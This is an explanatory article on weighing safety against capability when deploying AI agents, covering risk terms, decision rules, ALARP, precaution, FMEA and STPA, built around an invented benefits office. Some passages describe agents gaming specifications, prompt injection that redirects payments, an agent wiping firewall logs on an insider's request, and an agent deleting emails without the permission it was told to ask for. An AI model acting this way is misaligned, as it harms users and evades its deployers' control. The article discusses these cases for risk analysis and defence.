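# Putting safety before capability when deploying AI: assessing risk, testing, staged release and the cost of delay

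## What deploying an AI system involves and how it can go wrong

Deployment is the step at which an organisation puts an AI system into real use, where its outputs or actions affect people or other systems. A mistake can then stop a payment, delete a record or send a private letter to the wrong address. The organisation has to decide what the system may do, how much evidence it wants before starting the system, and what would make it switch the system off. One way to make these decisions is to put safety ahead of capability and speed. This approach uses a fairly small set of terms, many of which engineers developed long before AI.

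### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Most current models learned to do this from large amounts of data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Members of the public rarely use a model on its own, because developers combine it with other components into a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

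An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payments. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent's usual parts: a model that does the planning, written instructions, a memory, the tools, controls such as access limits and human approvals, and a log of what the agent did. The same model can answer questions in a chat window and, once somebody connects it to a payments database, move money. A deployer therefore needs to know more than which model a system contains.

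IMDA distinguishes two properties of the whole system, its action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the set of actions the system is able and permitted to take, which depends mainly on its tools. An agent that can only read a database cannot corrupt it, though it may still leak what it reads. Autonomy is how far the system decides for itself how to act, without a person's approval. It ranges from a person approving every step to a person at most auditing the record afterwards. An agent that chooses which files to search without approval, but cannot change any of them, has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space.

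Reversibility also matters, meaning whether someone can undo an action and how much time, effort and money that would take. For example, it is harder to take back an email sent to someone outside the organization than to move a wrongly booked meeting.

The more autonomously an AI system works, the more reliable it needs to be. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone if it succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the others. When the agent is only assisting, a person can catch its failures before they take effect.

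### Developer, deployer and affected public

The developer builds the model or the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. It may have built the model itself, but often it did not. For example, a company's customer-service chatbot may well run on another company's AI. The affected public are the people who experience the results. They may never use the system themselves, and they seldom had a say in choosing it.

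In principle, duties divide along the same lines. In the companion report on agents to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers are responsible for matching an agent's permissions to its task and building checks on its use of tools. Deployers adapt those permissions to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation. Cloud platforms supply the isolated environments in which the agent runs. The deployer's share is larger than many buyers may expect, because in practice the deployer controls what the agent can access. The deployer may also have less visibility into the agent than its supplier does, which IMDA counts as a factor that raises risk.

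The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A city office decides 10,000 housing-support cases a month. In each case, a household reports a new job, rent or member, and the office decides whether its payment continues, changes or stops. Staff wrongly stop payment in 0.5% of cases, or 50 households a month. The office is considering an AI agent, which it expects to wrongly stop payment in 0.2% of cases, or 20 households a month. The office is the deployer, an outside company is the developer, and the households are the affected public.

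The comparison counts only one kind of mistake, and the 0.2% is an expected rate rather than a measured one, so the agent may not be the safer choice it appears to be. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies in five countries wrote together, recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out deciding whether a family can pay its rent. IMDA is less restrictive and asks organisations to weigh the risk of each use against its benefit, though it notes that some uses do not suit agents at all. The office can justify going ahead only under IMDA's approach, and its case depends on how well it can establish what the agent will do.

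### How a system comes to act against its deployer's wishes

An unintended action is something the system does that its deployer did not want, whether or not an attacker is involved. These actions have different causes and need different remedies.

The simplest failure is plain error, where the task is clear but the agent gets it wrong, as when it books a medical appointment for the wrong date. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents through simulated customer-service work, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings, and checked the full record of each conversation for broken rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent violation across all the models, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. In the benefits office, an agent might mistake a monthly wage for a weekly one, conclude that the household earns about four times its real income, and stop the payment.

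Sometimes the agent misreads an instruction and does the wrong task competently. For example, a supervisor asks it to "close everything with no reply since March", meaning old correspondence, and it closes the households' claims. Such misreadings may deserve more attention than language models' well-known tendency to fabricate facts. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios for agents in 2,078 real job tasks. Misreadings of data, context or intent made up 13.9% of the scenarios, and fabrication 0.7%. Workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average. Because a model generated the scenarios, the percentages suggest which failures to look for but don't measure how often they happen.

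An agent can also take a shortcut that meets the stated goal to the letter but defeats its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. La Malfa and colleagues describe a quality-control agent that maximises its detection score by classifying every item as defective, which halts production. If the benefits office told its agent to shorten how long cases stay open, the agent could comply by refusing the complicated ones for lack of evidence.

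Excess permissions seldom cause a failure, but they determine how far its effects reach. A calendar assistant needs access only to its own user's meetings, but organisations often give it access to everyone's. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company lets an agent write almost anywhere on its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Similarly, a benefits agent that updates payment amounts doesn't need to edit bank details, but a default setting chosen for convenience might let it.

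Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without enough scrutiny, weakens human review, the most obvious safeguard. A caseworker who has approved sound recommendations all morning may approve an unsound one too. In 17% of the scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues collected, the risk was that workers would stop questioning or independently judging what the agent produced. Of the scenarios about erroneous actions, 69.5% involved an agent assisting a person rather than replacing one. The scenarios are imagined, but they fit an old finding from automation research that the more reliable a system is, the less practice people get at the skills they would need when it fails.

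An error in one step can also spread to later ones. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock even though they process the figure correctly. In the city, a wrong "payment stopped" entry could pass to the system that tracks rent arrears, which would then send the household a warning letter.

A single fault can also produce the same error in many cases at once, which is called a correlated failure. Suppose a large employer redesigns its payslips and the agent misreads every one of them. Human mistakes can cluster too, for example after bad training, but a tired caseworker usually gets one file wrong at a time. An average of 20 wrongly stopped payments a month could mean about 20 every month, or very few in most months and a large number in one.

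Finally, outsiders may manipulate the system. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can plant commands in material that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate describes phishing emails with hidden commands that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Someone could also hide a line in a tenancy agreement telling the benefits agent to pay a different account. Whether that works depends partly on the model and partly on whether anyone gave the agent access to bank details.

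### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard", "harm" and "risk", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably, and the distinctions help in cases like this one. The standard source is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the two main international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. The table follows it closely, except that harm here also includes losing income or a home. ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, which suits accidents with machines better than decisions by welfare offices.

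| Term | Meaning | In the invented benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | The agent misreads one employer's new payslips |
| Harm | Injury, damage or loss to people, property or the environment | A household cannot pay its rent |
| Exposure | How many people come into contact with the hazard, and how often | The households that send in those payslips |
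| Likelihood | How probable it is that the harm occurs | The chance that a misread payslip ends in missed rent |
| Severity | How bad the harm is if it occurs | An awkward week for a family with savings, eviction for one without |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place | Missed rent that checks, limits and appeals fail to prevent |

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Likelihood depends on exposure, on whether the hazardous event happens, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. If a phone call restarts a payment the same afternoon, the risk to households falls even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The office's two error rates, 0.5% and 0.2%, cover only wrongly stopped payments. To assess the risk, the office also needs to know what happens to the households afterwards.

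ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. What counts as tolerable depends on the context and on the values of the society concerned. ISO/IEC also warns against the common reading of "safe" as free of all risk, because every product carries some risk. To apply the definition, a deployer needs to set an acceptance threshold in advance, which is the level of residual risk above which it will not release the system.

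### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Organisations already know a good deal about deploying software. They test it against a specification, control who can change it, log what it does and keep a way back to the previous version. These practices still apply to AI systems. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) stress that AI models are software at their core, and advise organisations to use existing safety and security processes wherever possible and adapt them where AI requires it. The weak point is inferring from a passed test that a system will behave well in service, which is often sound for conventional software but much less reliable for an AI system.

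An AI agent's behaviour can vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each. Where a model allowed it, they set the "temperature", which governs deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. Results still differed because of small effects such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the server. Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. It also scores 1 if it fails all five, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Scores were low to modest across all the models, and two years of rapid gains in ability had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Aviation regulators, by contrast, require flight-critical software to execute deterministically.

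Newer models do better, but the gap has not closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model had already failed, so everyday failure rates should be lower. But reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills and among the easiest for people, which is awkward for an office that handles scanned letters.

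The range of inputs is also open-ended. A tester can list the valid entries in a date field, but not everything that a household might write about a change in its circumstances. Small differences in wording matter more than one would expect. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but did worse when someone rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning. Among the 12 best models in the tests by Kelly and colleagues, most groups of four variants that contained any failure contained only one. So success on one version of a question is imperfect evidence of success on similar versions, and most of the questions a benefits office receives will be similar, but not identical, to those it tested.

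The system also changes after release. Developers keep adjusting their models and the components around them, often for good reasons, and a deployer that rents access may have little control over the timing. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but before the final tests began, Google had retired it and was routing requests for it to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. They left the older model out of their results. A city office in the same position would have to ask whether its expected error rate of 0.2% still applied to the agent deciding its cases.

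## What giving safety priority means as a decision rule

The office cannot be certain of its expected error rate, so it needs a rule for deciding under doubt. "Safety before capability" can describe at least four such rules, and the same agent can pass under one and fail under another. A deployer may set a fixed limit on risk and take the most useful option below it. It may weight risk heavily and subtract it from the benefit. It may use safety only as a tie-breaker between options that are about equally useful. Or it may place the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the system.

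### A fixed limit or a heavy weight

Let B(x) stand for the benefit of an option x, and R(x) for its residual risk. With a fixed limit, the deployer picks

the x with the largest B(x), among the options where R(x) ≤ T,

where T is the acceptance threshold. With a heavy weight, it picks

the x with the largest B(x) − λR(x),

where λ (lambda) is the amount of benefit the deployer would give up to avoid one unit of risk. The larger λ is, the more safety counts.

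A smaller decision in the same office shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the office must decide who writes to households about their claims, and it scores three arrangements in points. The whole example, including the points, is invented.

| Who writes the letters | Benefit | Risk | Score when λ = 1 | Score when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write and send them | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| The agent drafts, staff check and send | 3 | 4 | −1 | −5 |
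| The agent writes and sends them | 12 | 10 | 2 | −8 |

The sending agent scores highest when λ is 1, and staff score highest when λ is 2. The drafting agent never scores highest at any value of λ, because it outscores staff only when λ is below 1 and outscores the sending agent only when λ is above 1.5. A fixed risk limit of 5 does select the drafting agent, because it is the most useful arrangement whose risk is no higher than 5.

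Any option selected by a weight can also be selected by a limit. If T is set equal to the risk of the highest-scoring option, any rival within that limit carries no more risk, so a rival with more benefit would have had a higher score. The reverse holds reliably only when each further unit of risk adds less benefit than the one before. In the table it adds more. Moving from staff to the drafting agent adds 1 point of benefit per point of risk, and moving on to the sending agent adds 1.5, so no weight selects the drafting agent, although the limit does. If drafting were worth 6 points instead of 3, those figures would be 2 and then 1, and any λ between 1 and 2 would select the drafting agent.

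Automation may often follow the pattern in the table, because much of the saving comes only when nobody has to handle the case. A slight change in λ can then move a deployer that relies on a weight from no agent to a fully autonomous one, skipping the supervised arrangement in between.

The rules also respond differently when the benefit grows. If automatic letters came to be worth 36 points, a deployer using a λ of 2 would switch from staff to the sending agent, which would now score 16. A limit of 5 would still exclude it. With a weight, a large enough benefit can justify any amount of risk. The limit's weakness is that it gives the deployer no reason to reduce risk below T, since a risk of 4.9 passes just as a risk of 0.1 does.

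An absolute ban on risk is a limit with T set to zero. No arrangement in the table meets it, because staff also sometimes send letters to the wrong address. The ban also rules out every option in the main decision, since staff wrongly stop 50 payments a month, the office expects the agent to wrongly stop 20, and closing the office would stop all payments. Someone who applies the ban only to the agent can reject it, but only by ignoring the 50 households whose payments staff wrongly stop each month.

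As λ rises without limit, the rule selects the option with the lowest risk, however little benefit it brings, so it doesn't reach the same deadlock. On the office's expected figures, that option is the new agent. Extreme caution about wrongly stopped payments would therefore favour the agent, provided the 0.2% is right and no other harm matters.

### Tie-breakers and the burden of proof

A deployer that treats safety as a tie-breaker chooses the most useful option and considers risk only when options are about equally useful. This works well enough for small choices. If two suppliers' agents handle the same number of cases an hour, the office takes the one that makes fewer wrong stops. But a tie-breaker can't keep out a very dangerous system that is clearly more useful than the alternatives, so it hardly gives safety priority. Its effect also depends on what counts as a tie. An office that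 treats options within 10% of each other as equal will choose based on safety far more often than one that requires an exact match.

The burden of proof concerns what to do when nobody knows R(x). Both formulas need a value for it, but in practice the deployer has only an estimate. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) build this uncertainty into their definition of acceptable safety in *Position*, a paper arguing that safety must come before the deployment of certain agents. They call an output acceptably safe at a given time if its expected harm, given what an observer has learned so far, is no higher than a threshold. A system can meet that condition today and later produce an output that exceeds the threshold.

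Sheth and colleagues write about open-ended agents, which keep generating new behaviour without a fixed goal. The benefits agent would not be one, though they place agents with lasting memory on the same continuum. They cite an agent that began deleting a user's emails even though the user had told it to ask before acting. It had lost that instruction when its working memory filled up and it compressed the contents. Testing the agent before its memory filled up would not have revealed the problem.

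Missing evidence counts against release if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to release the system, and in favour if it lies with the objectors. The office has an expected rate of 0.2% but no measurements, so it would wait under the first rule and release under the second, even if everyone agreed on the facts. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), leans towards the first. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions, HSE says it does not take an absence of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, though it adds that a persistent absence may be informative if people have searched thoroughly.

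A burden of proof is reasonable only if someone can meet it. Asking the office to prove that the agent will never wrongly stop a payment would bring back the ban on all risk. A workable burden of proof requires the office to show, with an agreed degree of confidence, that the risk is below T.

### Setting the threshold

The most obvious threshold is current practice. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises that managing the risk of an AI system that replaces human work requires a baseline for comparison. It also warns that baselines are hard to standardise, because AI systems do different tasks from people or do the same tasks differently. The office's baseline is 50 wrongly stopped payments a month, so an agent that really made 20 such errors a month would pass.

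That comparison can mislead. If 50 is already too many, beating it is a weak defence. An average can also hide who bears the errors. The agent might do better overall but much worse for households with irregular wages, whose payslips are harder to read. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* has staff assess individual risk for the hypothetical people who face the most of it. The benefits office could similarly set one threshold for all cases and another for the group with the highest error rate. It would also need a threshold for a single bad month, because a yearly average can hide a correlated failure.

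British safety law requires more than matching present practice. Employers must generally make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the meaning to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v National Coal Board, which weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. An employer may refuse a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not.

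In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation has to justify adopting a measure by showing that the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it must adopt the measure unless it can show that the cost exceeds the benefit by some factor d, which is greater than 1. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefit is worth in money.

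HSE has no formula for d and leaves it to case-by-case judgement, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb. Its nuclear division starts from figures that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. In terms of the earlier formulas, ALARP is a large weight that increases with the risk. The courts have reasoned in the same way. In one judgment that HSE quotes, the court held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

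The benefits office could apply the test to the simple safeguard of phoning each household before the agent stops its payment. If the calls cost two and a half times what the city thinks the prevented harm is worth, the office would reject them under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It could also refuse them with a factor of 2, but with a factor of 10 it would have to make them. The decision therefore depends largely on whether the city regards a missed rent payment as a low risk or a high one.

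The answer also depends on the estimate of harm. HSE expects organisations to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not worth taking. If twice as many households would miss their rent as the city first assumed, the calls would cost only 1.25 times the harm they prevent, and the office would have to make them even with a factor of 2. HSE also deducts from a measure's benefit any risk that it shifts to other people, so if the calls took caseworkers away from new applications, the office should subtract the harm that the delay caused those applicants.

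Under ALARP, HSE usually decides what is reasonably practicable by looking at established good practice, and it does not let organisations use a cost-benefit analysis to undercut that practice. ALARP does not require every conceivable safeguard or guarantee that no harm will occur. HSE objects to making everyone use state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances, because furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories. For new technology, there may be little established good practice. HSE then advises organisations to follow whatever good practice does apply and ask what more they could do to reduce the risk, with the presumption that they will do it.

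SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in the safety trade press, criticises the test, noting that the Edwards case was a personal-injury claim rather than a criminal one and came before the 1974 act on which Britain's present system rests. These points affect how far the courts should apply the test in prosecutions, but they matter less to a city that wants a sensible rule of its own. HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but in June 2025 it announced no intention of changing the principles of its wider framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

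Under that framework, HSE also sorts risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the top region whatever the benefits, unless the organisation can reduce them or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. People may tolerate risks in the middle region for the sake of the benefits, provided the risks are ALARP. Risks in the bottom region are small enough that HSE would not usually ask for further measures to reduce them.

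HSE suggests setting the upper boundary for the risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower one at 1 in a million for both. It describes these as guidelines and notes that the upper limits rarely come into play, because most industries do much better. This approach combines a fixed upper limit with a heavy weight on safety below it. The limit prevents a large benefit from justifying an extreme risk, and the weight maintains pressure to improve a system that is already below the limit.

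HSE has no such figures for lost income, so the benefits office would have to draw its own upper line. It could base that line on a type of decision instead of a rate, for example by never letting the agent stop payments to a household that already has an eviction notice. Such lines need not follow from accident statistics. Britain began to license companies that run certain adventure activities after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, although the historical death rate was low. HSE explains that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such activities. Residents may well expect similar care from an office that handles their rent.

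### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies have said in general terms that safety should come first, but they haven't given the numbers that would turn this into a rule. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It says they should plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". This advice applies until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

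This is more than a tie-breaker, because the agencies tell organisations to give up some efficiency for safety, though they do not specify how much. They also compare safety only with efficiency, while the benefits office has to compare one kind of safety with another. A shorter queue is an efficiency gain, but thirty fewer wrongly stopped payments a month would be a safety gain for the households concerned. The agencies offer no way to weigh that gain against the chance that a single fault stops hundreds of payments in one night.

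Their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks works more like a fixed limit, and it would exclude the office's plan. They also suggest reducing or abolishing low-value processes, an option that is easy to miss in a debate about whether to automate. If households did not have to report trivial changes in their income, there would be fewer cases to get wrong.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the best-known American guidance, says that if the risk from a system is unacceptable, its developers and deployers should stop work on it and stop using it "in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: serious damage is about to happen, people are already suffering severe harm, or the system could cause a catastrophe. An organisation therefore doesn't have to wait for damage before it stops. Because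 the pause lasts until the risks can be managed, whoever wants to restart has to show that they can be.

The words "in a safe manner" also matter for a deployer. If the city had moved its caseworkers to other jobs, switching the agent off overnight could leave 10,000 cases a month with nobody to decide them.

The clause sets a fixed limit but gives no figure for it. NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk is tolerable, guided by the law and the norms of its sector. It asks organisations without such guidance to define a reasonable level themselves. But it rejects a level of zero, arguing that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because some failures will happen anyway and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources.

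The framework is voluntary and often cited, but its status is unsettled because NIST is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those deletions concerns the clause on stopping, though the revision could still change it. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed NIST to use the term "super intelligence" in its communications. The agency's programme page still lists a team for the framework, under the old name.

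### Precaution and the risk of doing nothing

The question of who has to prove that an activity is harmful or safe is much older than AI. Environmental law addresses it through the precautionary principle, which grew out of German clean-air policy in the 1970s. *The Precautionary Principle* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's distinction between a mild form and a strong one. Under the mild form, a government may regulate an activity even without decisive evidence that it does harm. Under the strong form, when an activity may cause significant damage and the size or likelihood of that damage is very uncertain, the government should prevent the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

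The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, is close to the mild form. It rules out postponing cost-effective protection because full scientific certainty is lacking. A group of environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In the benefits office, the mild form would let the city require extra checks on the agent before anyone had shown that it makes serious mistakes. The strong form would keep the agent out until the office had shown that the agent does not make such mistakes.

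Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, does not object to the mild form but rejects the strong one because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health, safety or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. Setting T to zero causes the same problem. The strong form would forbid the agent because it might cut off a family's rent money, and would also forbid the present process because it already does so 50 times a month. In *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance.

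In *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steve Clarke argues that weak versions of the precautionary principle may be suitable for regulating new technology but hardly differ from cost-benefit analysis. He argues that strong versions do differ, but lead to paradox if applied consistently.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, the legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong form. He argues that it shifts the burden of proof, so that companies have to research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt, but that it does not demand that they eliminate all risk, nor does it ignore trade-offs. On this reading the principle escapes the paradox, because the office can produce evidence about its agent even though it could never make the agent free of risk. It also escapes Clarke's dilemma, because it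 does not let the office go ahead on a best guess, as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could.

Part of Sunstein's objection still holds, however. While the office gathers its proof, the present process keeps making mistakes, and a rule that examines only the new system ignores the households those mistakes affect. The remedy is to ask for evidence about the present process as well, and to count the harm from each month of waiting.

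Using the agent and not using it both carry risks, but those risks are not necessarily equal. HSE's framework calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the consequences could be irreversible. The office knows roughly how often its staff make mistakes. It knows much less about the agent, which is also more prone to correlated failures. The agent can therefore warrant more caution than the staff even if both are expected to wrongly stop the same number of payments. This is a stronger reason to start with a small, reversible use of the agent than to refuse it altogether.

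The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an answer to the precautionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to justify the restriction. More says they should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, keep any measure in proportion to the likely harm, and count both the costs of the restriction and the opportunities it forecloses. More and Sunstein thus agree that inaction has downsides. But More also wants to give innovators the benefit of the doubt, which does not follow from inaction having downsides.

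This default is harder to justify for the benefits office, because the argument for freedom to experiment is strongest when people experiment on themselves, and the office would be experimenting on households that never chose to take part. HSE's limits reflect a similar distinction. The limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them is ten times stricter than the limit for workers.

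Another difficulty is that the people who have to prove the danger may lack access to the evidence. The developer and the office hold the test results and logs, so a tenants' group could hardly prove in advance that the agent is unsafe. Even the office may struggle, because a developer may not be open about how it measured risk, as NIST notes. A failure to prove danger under these conditions is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

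More's default fits better where the stakes are low and staff can easily undo the results. If the office wanted to try an agent that only suggests headings for its internal meeting notes, demanding extensive proof would take effort better spent on the decisions about rent.

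## Finding the unintended actions before release

An acceptance threshold is useful only for risks that somebody has identified, so the benefits office has to work out what unwanted actions its agent might take before comparing it with a limit. Engineers call this hazard analysis and have many methods for it. For example, they can examine each part of a system for ways it could fail, or start from the losses and work back to the decisions that could cause them.

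### Going through the parts

The first method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A failure mode is a way a part or step can go wrong. Radiotherapy clinics use FMEA before they introduce new treatments, and *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes the usual procedure. A team from several professions maps each step of the work and tries to predict every way it could fail. The team then scores each failure for likelihood, severity and how easily someone would detect it.

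*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI. The parts to be analysed include the data, the tools and the people as well as the model. For each failure mode, the analyst also records the cause, a signal that would reveal the failure, and a control that would prevent it or limit the damage.

The benefits office would begin by following one reported change from the letterbox to the bank account. A scanner makes an image of the payslip, and a text-recognition program turns it into text. The agent reads the text, applies the rules and instructs the payment system, and a mailing program sends the household a letter. A few rows of the office's table, all invented here, might look like this.

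| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | Drops the decimal point in a wage | The income looks a hundred times too high | A huge jump from last month's wage | Hold the case for a caseworker |
| Agent | Treats a one-off bonus as regular pay | The payment stops | Earlier payslips show lower pay | Ask for another payslip before stopping |
| Payment system | Times out after accepting a stop, so the agent sends it again | A later restart cancels only one of the two stops | Two identical entries in the log | Accept each instruction only once |
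| Mailing program | Uses an old address | The household learns of the stop when its rent bounces | Returned post | Send a text message as well |

The table makes the team look at dull parts, such as the mailing program, that people would probably skip in a discussion about AI. It also uses the knowledge of the people who run each part.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is unsuitable for AI. FMEA comes from hardware engineering, where parts wear out or break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a flaw produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and only a design change removes the flaw. Khlaaf adds that searching individual parts for defects will not reveal failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

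The first objection is mainly about the likelihood scores, so an office can avoid much of it by using the table as a list of things to look for and not treating the scores as measured rates. The second objection is harder to avoid because some of the worst outcomes can occur when every part is working.

### Starting from the losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with that second problem. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or a machine gave the wrong instruction for the situation or failed to give a necessary one. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, which applies STPA to doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis, describes four steps. The analyst defines the losses, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and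 works out why each might happen. The benefits agent's action "stop payment" illustrates these steps, again with invented details.

The office starts by naming the losses it wants to prevent. Households could lose money they are entitled to, and the city could pay out money it doesn't owe. The hazard behind the first loss is that a household qualifies for support but has no payment running. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company, sets constraints at more than one level. For the office, the first would be that every household that qualifies gets its payment. The second would be that, if one doesn't, the office notices and restarts the payment before the rent is due.

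The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows show control. The city council sets the benefit rules, a policy team writes them into the agent's instructions, and the agent sends commands to the payment system. A supervisor can overrule or suspend the agent. Upward arrows show feedback. The payment system confirms each stop to the agent, complaints reach the supervisor, and the council gets monthly totals. Each controller acts on its own view of the situation, which may be out of date.

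The analyst then takes one downward arrow at a time and asks how that action could lead to a loss.

| How the action can be unsafe | "Stop payment" in the benefits office | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | A household leaves the city and the agent lets the payment run on | The city later demands months of money back |
| It is wrong | The agent stops payment to a household that still qualifies | The household cannot pay its rent |
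| It is mistimed | The agent stops payment before the deadline for sending in a payslip | The household loses money although it kept to the rules |
| It ends too soon | The agent lifts a stop before a check for identity theft is complete | The money goes to the thief |
| It lasts too long | The household sends the missing payslip but the stop stays in force | The household misses a second month's rent |

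In the last row, the agent was right to stop the payment, so a reviewer who checks only that decision will find no mistake. The office's expected error rate of 0.2% may also leave out such cases, depending on how the office defines a wrongly stopped payment.

The final step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. In this city the benefit rules change every two months. Suppose the council raises the income limit. The policy team emails the new limit to the caseworkers, but nobody is responsible for updating the agent's instructions, so the agent keeps applying the old one. It reads each payslip correctly, compares the income with the old limit, and sends a valid instruction to the payment system, which carries it out. Any household that reports a change and has an income between the old and new limits can lose a payment it is entitled to.

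This is a correlated failure, and the feedback may not reveal it quickly. If the office checks the agent's decisions with software that also contains the old limit, the check will miss the errors. Complaints will arrive only after households notice the missing money. At 10,000 cases a month, a one-week delay means the agent decides about 2,300 cases using the old limit. Most of those decisions will still be correct because most incomes are not between the two limits, so the problem is harder to see in the monthly totals. If the council lowers the limit instead, the same delay leads to the opposite unsafe action, in which the agent continues payments it should have stopped.

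The scenario shows that every rule needs a start date, and that a named person has to confirm on that date that the agent has the new version. Until that person confirms this, the agent must not stop any payment that depends on the changed rule. The office also has to decide how to handle cases that households report before the change but the agent decides after it.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in what AI companies publish about controlling their own agents. The published documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and other barriers in some detail, but do not identify who keeps the policies behind them up to date. Someone inside the companies may well do this job, but outsiders, including a city that buys an agent, cannot tell.

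Analysts can examine the supervisor's actions in the same way. One unsafe action in the study is ordering an agent to be shut down only after it has done damage. The warning may sit in a queue, or the organisation may take too long to approve the order. The benefits office would have both problems if complaints went to a general inbox and only a weekly management meeting could suspend the agent.

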